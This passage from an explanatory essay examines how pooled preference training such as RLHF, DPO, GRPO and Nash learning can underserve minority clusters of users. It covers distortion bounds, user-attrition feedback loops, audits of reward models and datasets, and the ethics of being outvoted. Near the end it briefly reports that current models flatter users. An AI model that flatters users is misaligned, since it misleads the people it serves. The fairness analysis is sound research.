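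P-GRPO would not change the figures in this example. It uses the mean and standard deviation of the cluster's past rewards instead of those of each set of responses. For a cluster with pass rate ρ, the mean is ρ and the standard deviation is √(ρ(1 − ρ)). GRPO approximates the same values when the set is large, so the average advantages are again 0.60, 1.00 and 0.60.

Small sets of sampled responses do cause a problem for badly served clusters. If the model samples eight responses and all of them fail, the rewards are identical and GRPO learns nothing from the prompt. At a pass rate of 0.1, this happens 43 per cent of the time. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that leaving out sets whose responses all pass or all fail biases the remaining advantages, and that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias without eliminating it. A record of past rewards, like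 the one P-GRPO keeps, would still produce a signal from an all-fail set. This may partly explain why P-GRPO beat GRPO in Wang and colleagues' tests. P-GRPO's lead disappeared when they assigned users to clusters at random, so knowing the clusters evidently helped, but a more accurate baseline would explain that even if GRPO does not suppress minorities.

Normalisation could hurt a minority in a setting that Wang and colleagues do not analyse, where one pooled reward model scores every response. Dividing by the standard deviation discards the size of the differences between scores. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses per set, only the sign of the difference remains. A 51 to 49 split in preferences then has the same effect on the policy as a 90 to 10 split. In an idealised case with two possible responses, equally likely at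 the start, and β = 0.1, the policy would end up giving the majority's response more than 99.9 per cent of the time under either split. Without the division, the 51 to 49 split would lead to a policy that gives the majority's response 60 per cent of the time.

It is unclear how much this matters in practice. In the same paper, a model trained on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of opinion-survey questions, did nearly as well with the division as without it when two answers were sampled per question, and slightly worse with it when four were sampled. However, the paper's rewards depend on the other answers in the set, while an ordinary reward model scores each answer separately.

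### When badly served users leave

Developers train new versions of their models, and some of the data for the next version come from users of the current one. If people who get poor answers stop using the product or stop giving feedback, their cluster supplies less of the next round's data. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied this loop years before chatbots trained with RLHF became widespread. In their model, the expected number of users in cluster k changes from one round to the next according to

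$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(\text{loss}_k) + b_k$$

where ν is the fraction of current users who stay, which falls as their loss (a measure of how badly the model serves them) rises, and b_k is the number of newcomers.

Suppose that in every round 80 new users join a larger cluster and 20 join a smaller one, and the product keeps 95 per cent of the larger cluster's users but only 80 per cent of the smaller one's. The clusters settle at 1,600 and 100 users, so the smaller cluster's share falls from 20 per cent to about 6 per cent. Newcomers keep it from reaching zero. If all users supply feedback at the same rate and always choose their own cluster's response, the smaller cluster's response would fall from 20 per cent to about 6 per cent of the output of a policy trained from an even start with β = 1. The worse service could then drive more people away. With β = 0.1, that response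 would almost vanish in the first round, and later rounds would destroy the data that a developer needs to notice or repair the problem.

Hashimoto and colleagues also showed that the loop can start when groups are treated equally. They simulated two groups with the same number of users and a model that was similarly accurate for both, with high accuracy. By chance, one group had slightly fewer data points, so the next model was slightly less accurate for it. After 500 rounds, almost none of the data came from that group.

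Whether a small difference grows depends on how sharply the model responds to the mix of users and how sharply users respond to the model. In one of their examples, half the users want the answer −1, half want +1, and the model gives the average, zero. This serves both halves equally well, but if the fraction of users who stay falls exponentially with the squared error, any small imbalance between the groups grows. If the model gives the median instead, it jumps to the larger group's answer as soon as one group is larger, and no pattern of user retention can make the equal outcome stable. A policy trained without a KL penalty behaves like the median, since it moves entirely to one response once 51 per cent of users prefer it.

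A group that starts out larger can also shrink. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) simulated similar dynamics under several fairness rules, and under some of them the group with more newcomers lost most of its share over time. This happened when the model could serve the smaller group more accurately, because increasing that group's share lowered the average loss. A rule that required equal loss for both groups kept both represented.

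Current chatbots meet one condition for such a loop, since Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta all disclose training on some user interactions. The loop would be stronger if more of the preference data came from users, because paid annotators do not quit when the product suits them badly. Users also leave for other reasons, such as price or a better competitor, and those who stay may stop giving feedback. A company could test for the loop by using its logs to track retention and feedback rates for each preference cluster across several model versions.

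## Does pooled training serve users well on average?

A comparison records only which response somebody picked, but maximising average satisfaction would require feedback that also shows how much people care. This weakens a common defence of pooling, that it maximises average satisfaction even though some users lose out.

Suppose the tenant's question has two possible replies, and each reply has a utility between 0 and 1 for every user. Sixty per cent of users prefer the long reply, but only by 0.1. The other 40 per cent find long texts hard to read and prefer the short reply by 0.9. If everyone picks the reply they prefer, the long one wins by 60 to 40. Yet the short one has the higher average utility, by 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30.

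### What choices reveal about strength

People do not always pick the response they prefer, and how consistently they pick it gives some information about how much they care. If κ is 4.6, a person picks a worthless response over a perfect one 1 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the 60 per cent who barely care then pick the long reply 61 per cent of the time, while the 40 per cent who care a lot pick the short reply 98 per cent of the time. The short reply therefore wins 63 per cent of the pooled comparisons. The long reply would win only if κ were above 16, which would mean that people chose much more consistently.

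So pooled comparisons reflect how strongly people prefer a response, but imperfectly, because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens out as preferences get stronger. A preference of 0.1 raises a person's chance of picking the response they prefer to 11 percentage points above one half, but a preference ten times as strong raises it to only 49 points above.

Because of this flattening, a developer cannot calculate average utility from the pooled probabilities. A population in which everybody prefers the short reply by 0.11 would produce the same 63 per cent, but switching to that reply would gain 0.11 on average instead of 0.30. Halpern and colleagues show more generally that two populations can produce identical comparison data and differ in average utility, unless the curve that links utility differences to choices is a straight line. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali,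 Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that a developer cannot learn even the ranking of responses by average utility from anonymous comparisons, however many it collects.

In one of their examples, three equally common types of user want summaries. The first values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0, and the second reverses these values. The third values a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33 and medium ones average 1, but with κ = 1 the medium summary wins 50.3 per cent of its comparisons with each of the others, so the reward model ranks it first. The practical effect depends on the KL penalty. With β = 0.1 and a model that initially gives each length equally often, the trained model would give the medium summary only 36 per cent of the time.

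All of this assumes that κ is the same for everyone. If it varies, a careless annotator looks just like one with weak preferences, and a cluster whose members label in a hurry will seem to care very little.

### Two comparisons from the same person

With one comparison per person, a developer cannot tell indifferent annotators from two equal camps with strong opposing preferences. Asking each person about the same pair twice can distinguish these cases, because indifferent people repeat their answer only half the time, while people with full-strength preferences repeat theirs 98 per cent of the time if κ = 4.6.

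For this to work, the developer must record which labels came from the same person, and pooling discards that record. The person's preferences must also be the only thing linking the two answers, since someone who remembers the first answer and sticks to it will look like someone with a strong preference. Asking about two different pairs avoids the memory problem but requires an assumption about how preferences over the two pairs are related. Halpern and colleagues recently reported that, when utilities are linear in a response's features and what they call "mild structural conditions" hold, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of user types, and therefore the average.

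Without such structure, two comparisons from the same person allow only an approximation. Shirali and colleagues use these pairs to estimate how much users vary in the strength of their preferences, and correct DPO for that variance. In a small simulation with three user types and 40 possible responses, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average utility.

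An exact method for finding the average utility difference needs a label from every user type on every pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model with κ = 1, a type's odds of picking A over B are e raised to its utility difference. The odds of all types picking A rather than all picking B are the product of their separate odds, which is e raised to the sum of their utility differences. Dividing that sum by the number of types gives the average.

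The method therefore learns only from unanimous comparisons. In the summary example, the three types would agree less than 2 per cent of the time when comparing a long summary with a short one. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, no loss function of the usual kind that trains the policy directly can use the other comparisons and still reach the right policy. A developer can avoid discarding those comparisons by fitting a reward model to each type and averaging the scores, but must then know everyone's type and train several models.

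### How large can the loss be?

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much average user utility a developer can lose by training on pooled comparisons. They measure this loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the trained policy delivers. A distortion of 1 means the policy achieves the best possible average, while a distortion of 2 means users may get only half of it. They analyze one prompt at a time and assume unlimited comparisons, utilities between 0 and 1, and the same κ (which they write as β) for everyone.

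Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose 18.7 per cent of users value response A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. With κ = 4.6, every response wins exactly half its comparisons with every other, even though A has an average utility of 0.187 and the others have 0.081. With one comparison per person, no training method can find A except by luck, and if there are many responses it will usually choose one with less than half A's average utility. The users who lose are a statistical minority with a strong preference.

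As the majority's utility for the other responses shrinks towards zero, the ratio approaches a lower bound that holds for every method:

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

At κ = 4.6 this is 2.34, and for large κ it is close to κ/2. It rises with κ because the more reliably people choose, the less they reveal about how much they care.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. It treats training as a game between two policies that answer the same prompt, without using a reward model. A policy's payoff is the chance that people prefer its answer, and the developer looks for the policy that does best against its toughest opponent. Because the game is symmetric, that policy wins at least half its comparisons with every permitted rival, including the policy with the highest average utility. Developers approximate it by training a policy against opponents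 generated from its earlier versions.

To get from win rates to utilities, Gölz and colleagues enclose the Bradley–Terry curve between straight lines, which gives

$$P(x \succ y) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \kappa\,\big[\,L\,\bar{u}(x) - \ell\,\bar{u}(y)\,\big]$$

Here ū is average utility, L = 1/4 is the curve's slope at zero, and ℓ is its average slope between zero and κ. If x comes from the Nash policy and y from the best policy, the left side is at least zero on average, so the best policy's average utility is at most L/ℓ times the Nash policy's. That ratio equals the lower bound above.

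For single-reward training without a KL penalty, the proof has to compare both the winning response and the best response with the full set of responses. It therefore uses the straight lines twice, which gives the square of the ratio, about 5.5 at κ = 4.6. DPO has the same distortion as single-reward training in this analysis.

| Method | Distortion without a KL penalty | Distortion with a limit on KL divergence |
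|---|---|---|
| Best possible with one comparison per user | About κ/2 | About κ/2 |
| Nash learning | About κ/2 | About κ/2 |
| Single-reward training | At least about κ, at most of order κ² | Can grow exponentially with κ |

The entries apply when κ is large. A second comparison from each user would not improve the guarantee of either trained method, because both use only the pooled win rates. Gölz and colleagues show that the κ/2 bound still holds for any rule that never favours a response that loses the majority vote against every other response. In a slightly modified version of the coin-toss example, the response that is best on average loses all of these votes.

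### What drives the exponential case

The last column uses a fixed limit on KL divergence instead of a penalty, but each penalty weight corresponds to some limit. The trouble arises when people mostly compare responses that the starting model hardly ever produces.

Suppose, with κ = 4.6, that 3.5 per cent of users value response B at 1 and responses A and C at 0. The rest value C at 1, A at 0.22 and B at 0. Average utility is about 0.97 for C, 0.21 for A and 0.035 for B. Nearly every comparison in the data involves C. B beats C 4.4 per cent of the time, mainly because the few users who want B nearly always pick it. A beats C 4.3 per cent of the time, because users who mildly like A still nearly always pick C over it. The reward model therefore scores B slightly above A. A would easily beat B in a direct comparison, but the data contain too few comparisons between them to change the ranking.

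This would do no harm if the policy could switch to C. But if the starting model almost never produces C, the KL limit prevents the policy from switching to it while allowing it to move freely between A and B. Training moves the policy to B, which has a sixth of A's average utility, so a developer trying to maximise average utility would fall far short. At κ = 10, the same construction can make A's average utility about 640 times B's. The 3.5 per cent benefit greatly and the majority loses, so a poor average does not always mean that training favoured the larger cluster.

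Gölz and colleagues also show that, for any given κ, distortion can be unbounded if the developer does not draw the two responses in each pair independently.

### Is single-reward training a decent utilitarian method after all?

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) attribute the exponential result to the mismatch between the comparison data and the starting model. They analyse single-reward training with reward clipping, which keeps the scores within a fixed range. Let B be an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio of a response's frequency in the comparison data to its frequency in the starting model's output. In a representative case, distortion is of order κB, ignoring logarithmic factors. When the two distributions match, it is of order κ, which is within a constant factor of the best possible.

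The two papers' results are compatible, although their titles and tone suggest a disagreement. Gölz and colleagues need an extreme mismatch for their exponential example, and they explicitly left the matched case open. Oko and colleagues settle that case for clipped rewards. Nash learning may still have an advantage, since a constant factor can matter. The lower bound of about κ for single-reward training without clipping also covers the matched case, and it is twice the figure for Nash learning.

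How reassuring this is depends on the size of the mismatch in practice. The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. A mismatch arises when a developer reuses comparisons of another model's responses instead of sampling both responses from the starting model. For long texts, B could then be large even if the two models write in similar ways. For example, if the starting model gives each token of a 200-token reply half the probability that the other model gives it, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for the whole reply is about 139. The guarantee would then be weak, though the actual loss might still be small.

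There is little evidence about the ordinary losses from pooling, as opposed to the worst cases. Shirali and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on chatbot conversations relabelled by three simulated user types, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. A reward model trained on the pooled labels ranked 89.6 per cent of test pairs correctly by average utility, compared with 93.9 per cent for one trained on unanimous labels. For policies trained with DPO, the figures were 67.4 and 71.7 per cent. Pooling therefore lowered accuracy by about four points, much less than the gap between the reward model and the DPO policy. The researchers got unanimous labels by asking the simulated users again until they agreed, which would be very expensive with real people.

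They also estimated utilities from the answers to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. For 306 of the questions, changing how often each answer appeared in the comparisons changed the Borda ranking, and for 136 it changed the winner. Average utility does not depend on how often each answer appears. These results show that the Borda ranking is sensitive to how often each answer is compared, but they do not measure how much chatbot users lose, because the respondents were describing themselves and their opinions, not judging an assistant's replies.

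### What a good average leaves open

Shirali and colleagues argue that average utility is the natural target for a single policy. Choices depend only on differences in utility, so adding a constant to all of one person's utilities changes none of that person's choices. It also raises every response's average by the same amount, so the ranking of responses stays the same. Under maximin, the added constant could change which group counts as worst served, and therefore which response wins. They prove that only weighted sums of utilities avoid this problem. They consider equal weights the obvious choice, but accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. Because the argument is about what can be learned from comparisons, it does not show that the average is fair, and other rules become usable if the developer can find a common zero point for utilities.

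Suppose 90 per cent of users value A at 1 and B at 0, and the other 10 per cent value them the other way round. A policy that always gives A has an average utility of 0.9, the highest possible, but the minority gets nothing. Giving B a tenth of the time would lower the average to 0.82. B would be the better response on average only if the minority cared more than nine times as strongly as everyone else. Nash learning without a KL penalty would also give A every time, because A wins the majority vote. Gölz and colleagues call a high average "necessary, but not sufficient" for serving people who disagree.

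Over many such prompts, the average is 0.9 whether a different tenth of users loses each time or the same tenth loses every time.

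## How under-represented are minorities in real data and models?

Researchers can tell whether the same users repeatedly lose only if preference data record who made each choice, and few public datasets did so until recently. The newer data show that people disagree considerably about what an assistant should say, and that language models' default answers cover only part of that range. Reward models also match some groups' choices several percentage points less often than others'. It is much less clear how much pooling contributes to these gaps.

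### Who supplies the feedback in public datasets

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, born in 75 countries, to hold 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants wrote their own prompts and rated the responses on a slider. At the researchers' request, some prompts were about values or controversial subjects. Each rating links to a profile that includes the person's age, gender, ethnicity and religion.

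Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) released a larger dataset called Community Alignment in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a study led from Meta. They compared it with PRISM and with HH, an older set of comparisons from Anthropic.

| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
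| Choices linked to individuals | No | Yes | Yes |
| People in demographically balanced samples | None | 473 (US, UK) | 2,215 (US, France, Italy, Brazil, India) |

The average HH annotator supplied nearly 1,500 comparisons. Even if Anthropic had drawn its 115 annotators at random from the whole population, there would have been about a one-in-three chance that none came from a cluster making up 1 per cent of that population.

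The newer datasets also under-represent some of the world's users. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM's participants skew White, Western and educated. They also told the models to keep responses to 50 words or fewer so that length would not sway the ratings, which means PRISM cannot be used to identify a group of people who prefer long answers. Community Alignment covers only five countries, and its annotators work through a data-labelling platform, so it leaves out people who would never take such work.

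Before talking to any AI models, PRISM participants also rated the importance of several model qualities from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness received average ratings of 86 to 89, with most participants in agreement. Value alignment averaged 54 with a standard deviation of 26, so opinions ranged from strong agreement to strong disagreement that it is important.

The open-ended answers that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed came from the same participants and show similar splits. Fifteen per cent mentioned how human-like the model should be. Of those, 57 per cent wanted it to seem human and 33 per cent did not. Another 11 per cent mentioned safety restrictions, of whom 65 per cent were in favour and 23 per cent against.

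Demographic traits only loosely predicted what people asked for. In an exploratory analysis, people with graduate degrees were about 11 percentage points more likely than others to ask for truthfulness. About half of the whole sample asked for it, so people with and without graduate degrees were both divided. An audit that compares demographic groups can therefore miss people who share a preference but are spread across all the groups.

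### Models' answers vary less than people's choices

Zhang and colleagues also ran the largest comparison so far between the responses people choose and those models write. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice or help with writing, and picked one of four responses to each.

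For most prompts, the responses differed along one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey, an international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress personal autonomy. One response stood at each end of the dimension, one was balanced, and one was the default answer of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. The researchers scored each choice 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged each person's scores. They then had 21 language models write their own answers to the same prompts and used GPT-4o to judge where each answer fell on the dimension.

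In every country, people's scores clustered around the middle but reached well into all four combinations of values. When answering in English, all 21 models scored almost entirely within the secular and self-expressive combination. Only 41 per cent of people had scores at or above the models' lowest scores on both dimensions. The models' lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers. The study first appeared in July 2025, so it does not cover the flagship models of 2026.

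The 41 per cent is not the share of people whom the models satisfy, because people chose from a menu while the models wrote freely. The main analysis also leaves out every choice of the default Llama answer, which removes the cases in which a person liked what a model normally writes.

Chance also makes people look more varied than they are. Each participant saw only about seven prompts per dimension, if the two dimensions had equal numbers. If participants picked at random among the three scored responses, their averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.15 on the 0-to-1 scale. But those averages would scatter evenly around the middle, so random choices cannot explain why all the models lean the same way.

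The narrowness also affects training. Developers usually collect preferences by sampling several responses from a model, and annotators cannot express a preference for a kind of answer they never see. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four responses to a prompt, the set included a traditional one only 15 per cent of the time and a survival-oriented one 30 per cent of the time.

To test the consequences, the researchers used GPT-4o in place of human annotators. For each of the four values, it labelled responses to PRISM prompts, always picking the one closer to that value. The researchers trained Llama models on these labels, then had GPT-4o compare each model with the version before fine-tuning. Models trained on ordinary candidate responses, including PRISM's original ones from 21 different models, did little better than chance. When a single model wrote four deliberately different responses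 to each prompt, the win rate rose to around 70 to 90 per cent.

In this experiment, every label in a given training set expressed the same preference and training still failed to teach it, so pooling cannot explain this kind of failure. Because GPT-4o both supplied the labels and judged the results, the experiment shows what a model can learn from such data, but not whether real people would prefer the trained model.

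### Do reward models agree less with some groups?

*Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) compared nine openly available reward models with the choices of PRISM participants. The reward models have 2 to 27 billion parameters and are built on language models from 2023 and 2024. For each demographic group, the researchers calculated how often a reward model ranked two responses the same way as the user did. The gap is the difference in this rate, in percentage points, between the group a model matched best and the group it matched worst.

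| Attribute | Smallest gap | Median gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 | 10.1 | 16.1 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 | 7.4 | 11.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| Location | 2.7 | 5.8 | 8.1 |
| Age | 1.0 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Gender | 0.8 | 2.3 | 5.6 |

Differences by ethnicity were statistically significant for all nine reward models, and differences by religion and location were significant for eight. The median gaps are much smaller than the roughly 30-point gap that Chakraborty and colleagues found between two simulated groups with opposite instructions. That makes sense, because members of different religions or ethnic groups will agree about many pairs of responses.

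The audit's gaps are hard to interpret, partly because the gap between the best and worst groups tends to grow with the number of groups, even if all the differences are due to chance. The study lists ten religious groups but only three genders, and some of the religious groups are probably very small in a sample of 1,500. If comparisons were independent, as the significance tests assume, the agreement rate for a group with 400 of them would have a standard error of about 2.4 points. The true uncertainty is greater, because one person's ratings of four responses produce six comparisons that are not independent.

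Participants also wrote their own prompts, and Kirk and colleagues found that the topics varied somewhat with identity. Any reward model would match a group's choices less often if the group's prompts drew four nearly identical answers, or if its members rated carelessly. A fairer test would have members of every group rate the same responses, and would check how consistent each member's own ratings are.

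In a second test, Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o to simulate a member of each group answering controversial questions, and scored the answers with a reward model. Answers in the voice of a non-religious person averaged −6.3, compared with −7.1 for a Muslim and −7.2 for a Buddhist. The scores have no natural unit, and GPT-4o's answers as a Buddhist may be stereotyped or badly written. The test is therefore weak evidence about how a reward model would treat answers that real Muslims or Buddhists endorse.

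The evidence on dialect also relies on artificial material. Li and colleagues list a 2025 audit by Mire and colleagues, which used synthetic data to test 17 reward models for bias against African American English. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite a 2024 study in *Nature* by Hofmann and colleagues, which found that language models make covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect. As with age and caste discrimination, something other than the feedback could be causing this bias.

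### Where the 99 per cent figure comes from

Papers about RLHF often repeat that trained models put more than 99 per cent of their probability on the majority's opinion. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, present this as a finding about RLHF models in general. Xiao and colleagues make a similar claim about large language models and trace it to Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*

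The original finding is narrower. Santurkar and colleagues gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer letter and compared the results with the answers of Americans in 60 demographic groups. One model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 from 2022, typically assigned more than 99 per cent probability to a single option. They describe this behaviour as quite unique among the nine.

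One model from 2022 gave almost the same answer every time to most survey questions, but this was not always the answer that most Americans chose. On contentious topics, it was often the most common answer among liberals and moderates. For example, nearly all the model's answers about Joe Biden expressed approval.

The format may also exaggerate the certainty. The researchers left refusals out of the calculation and caution that a model may behave differently when it writes freely. Later results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that written answers are less extreme, at least on everyday prompts. If four sampled responses include a traditional one 15 per cent of the time, traditional responses must make up between 4 and 15 per cent of all responses. This counts against applying the 99 per cent figure to language models in general, although it is not a direct check because the prompts and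 models were different.

Santurkar and colleagues also scored how closely each model's answers matched each group's, where 1 is a perfect match. The table compares text-davinci-003 with davinci, an OpenAI model that had only been pre-trained.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
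| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The tuned model matches every group less well than the untuned one. The lowest income group went from the best matched of the five income groups to the worst, but the differences between groups are small compared with the overall fall in match.

Much of that fall could come from greater certainty alone. The score is higher when less probability has to move along the scale of answers to turn one distribution into the other, and when it has to move less far. Suppose 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of people choose four answers that run from "a great deal" to "not at all". A model that gives each answer equal probability scores 0.83, while a model that always gives the most popular answer scores 0.67. A pre-trained model can get a fairly high score by giving the answers nearly equal probability, without representing anybody's views very well.

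All nine models matched some groups poorly, including people aged 65 and over, the widowed and those who often attend religious services. A lack of annotators from these groups cannot be the whole cause, because the models trained without any human feedback matched them poorly too. It may be part of the cause, since OpenAI had reported almost no workers over 65 in an earlier RLHF project.

### Is pooling responsible?

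Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one. If an assistant always gives the secular reply, the user can't tell why from the reply alone. Secular annotators may have outvoted religious ones. The starting model may never have produced a religious reply for anyone to choose, because of its pre-training text or the example answers it learned from. A written principle may favour replies that suit people of any religion, or the developer may have decided that an assistant should not presume a user's faith.

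The change in order between the untuned davinci and the tuned text-davinci-003 arose after pre-training, so the pre-training text alone does not explain it. But tuning on human feedback does not always have this effect. AI21's tuned model matched much the same groups as its untuned ones. The groups that OpenAI's tuned models matched best resembled the workers in its earlier project, who were mostly young and college-educated. Santurkar and colleagues warn against concluding that those workers caused the shift, since OpenAI has not disclosed the data or workforce behind its production models.

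Li and colleagues describe another before-and-after study, by Ryan and colleagues in 2024, which found that preference training improved models more for some parts of the world than for others. Such comparisons identify the stage at which a gap appears, but they do not separate the effect of outvoting from the effects of the annotators' instructions or the choice of candidate responses, which are part of the same stage.

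Comparing reward models built on the same base model doesn't isolate the effect of annotators either. RM-Mistral-7B and Eurus-RM-7B are one such pair, trained on different preference data. The gap by religion is 14.9 points for RM-Mistral-7B and 9.9 for Eurus-RM-7B, and the gap by location is 8.1 and 5.1. The gap by marital status is larger for Eurus-RM-7B, at 5.1 points compared with 2.2. Something after pre-training evidently affects these gaps, but two preference datasets can differ in their prompts and responses as well as in their annotators.

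Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that flattery in current models confirms that the majority has outweighed people who dislike human-like or relationship-seeking AI. They may be right, but models could also flatter users if those people had never labelled anything, or if they had chosen flattering responses despite what they say they want. People's choices do not always follow their stated wishes. Truthfulness was the most common request in the survey, but Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that users picked the response with the most factual errors in two of the 50 PRISM conversations they sampled.

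To isolate the effect of pooling, a study would have to keep the starting model, prompts and candidate responses the same throughout. Several people from each cluster would label the same pairs of responses. The researchers would then train one model on the pooled labels, another with more weight on the smaller cluster's labels, and a separate model on each cluster's labels alone. They would repeat the training with and without the developer's written principles and instructions. New members of each cluster, rather than a judge model, would compare the results.

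| Result for the smaller cluster | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| The starting model already serves it badly, and preference training changes little | Pre-training text or example answers |
| A model trained only on its own labels serves it no better | Candidate responses that are too alike, or a weak training method |
| Its own model serves it well, the pooled model does not, and extra weight narrows the gap | Pooling |
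| The gap appears only with the developer's principles or instructions | Written principles or deliberate policy |

More than one of these could be true, and the study would then measure how much each contributes. Community Alignment already has some of the needed data. It has 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each, its candidate responses differ by design, and it links choices to individuals. Outside researchers could run most of the study on open models today, but for commercial assistants, only the developer has the labels, the instructions and the intermediate versions of the model.

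## When is being outvoted a fairness harm?

Proof that pooling caused a gap between two clusters would not show that the gap was unfair. People often lose out without being wronged. For example, a customer who dislikes a café's music has no claim against the customers who like it. Two examples from the technical literature help to distinguish unfair losses from other losses, because pooled training handles them in the same way but most people would judge them very differently.

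The first example comes from *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024), which describes one group of users that prefers concise answers and another that prefers detailed ones. Suppose the users who prefer concise answers are outnumbered, so the model writes detailed ones.

The second is the college-admissions assistant imagined by Siththaranjan and colleagues, which learns to say less about the Pell Grant because its mostly high-income customers prefer other content. This slightly improves outcomes for most users but drastically harms low-income students, who rely on the assistant's recommendations to understand how they can afford college. Because the example is hypothetical, it shows only what pooling could do.

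### What the losers lose

Research on algorithmic fairness often separates allocative harms, where a system withholds money, jobs or opportunities, from representational harms, where it demeans a group or leaves it out. In *Justice After Identity*, an essay on language models and theories of justice, Neuman (2026) warns that the word "bias" covers both, along with several other problems with different causes and remedies. For pooled feedback, it helps to add two more kinds of harm, worse service and exclusion from the procedure.

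| Kind of harm | Users who want short answers | Low-income applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld resources | None | Indirect: they may never claim a grant they qualify for |
| Worse service | Mild for most: more to read | Serious: the advice omits what they most need |
| Demeaning or absent representation | Hardly any | Plausible: the assistant writes as if every family can pay |
| Exclusion from the procedure | Possible, with little at stake | Likely, with a lot at stake |

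In the first row, the government, not the assistant, awards the grant, so a student loses money only if nobody else mentions the grant. A student with a good school counsellor may lose nothing. The harm is greatest for students who have no other adviser, and they are probably also the ones who rely on the assistant most.

A group can be missing from the annotator pool as well as from the output. Coyne argues that if annotators are meant to provide evidence of a community's views, an unrepresentative pool is itself a representational harm, comparable to a minority's absence from politics or art. On that view, low-income students left out of the pool have a complaint even if the assistant serves them well. The argument is weaker for people who like short answers, because nobody's social standing depends on whether that group is represented.

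The financial-aid example is persuasive partly because hiding the information both lowers average utility and is unfair. Suppose 80 per cent of users are high-income and each gains 1 unit from not seeing the information, while each low-income user loses 100. The average user is then 19.2 units worse off, so a developer who cared only about average utility would want to restore the information. If each low-income user loses 3 units instead, the average user gains 0.2. The objection then has to rest on the unfairness of making people who started with less worse off for the small convenience of people who started with more.

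Averaging can also fail everyone. In one of Poddar and colleagues' simulations, users wanted an agent in a maze to reach different goals, and the policy trained on the averaged reward went to a wrong one. This is a defect of the method, but no group gained at another's expense.

### Was there a fair vote?

The simplest defence of pooling is that losing a fair vote wrongs nobody. When people who disagree must share one decision, somebody has to lose, and counting every view equally is a respectable way to choose.

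Majority rule works best where one decision has to bind everyone, as with the route of a road. An assistant can give two students different answers to the same question. The high-income customers said what they wanted to see on their own screens. None of them said that other students shouldn't hear about the grant, but training on their answers keeps those students from hearing about it.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what a person gets, from external preferences, about what other people get, and objected to counting external ones. Pooled training can apply what some people want for themselves to others, turning personal preferences into external ones that nobody expressed. That seems to be the core of the complaint in the financial-aid case, and it doesn't require any ill will from the majority. The defence is still partly right, though, because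 an assistant that knows nothing about the person asking needs a default, and all its users share it.

It is also doubtful that annotation is a vote. Coyne argues that annotators can have authority over a model only if they are a random or representative selection of the population and the developer agrees to be bound by them. A single annotator has no such authority. By Coyne's account, OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, instead described aligning the model to the researchers' own preferences and counting it against applicants for annotation work if they agreed with the researchers less than 75 per cent of the time.

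*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), a paper on collective control of AI, observes that RLHF resolves disagreements between paid annotators only implicitly. No one asks an electorate to vote or announces a result. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, go further and argue that RLHF is a technique for building norms into a system, not a procedure for choosing them. In their view, either experts or the public could choose the norms beforehand.

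If there was no vote, a company can't use one to excuse the result. Coyne warns of a kind of responsibility laundering, in which a developer advertises its annotators' independent judgement while keeping control of the outcome. But without a vote, the outvoted user can't claim that the voting was unfair either, and has to argue instead that the company decided badly or had no right to decide alone.

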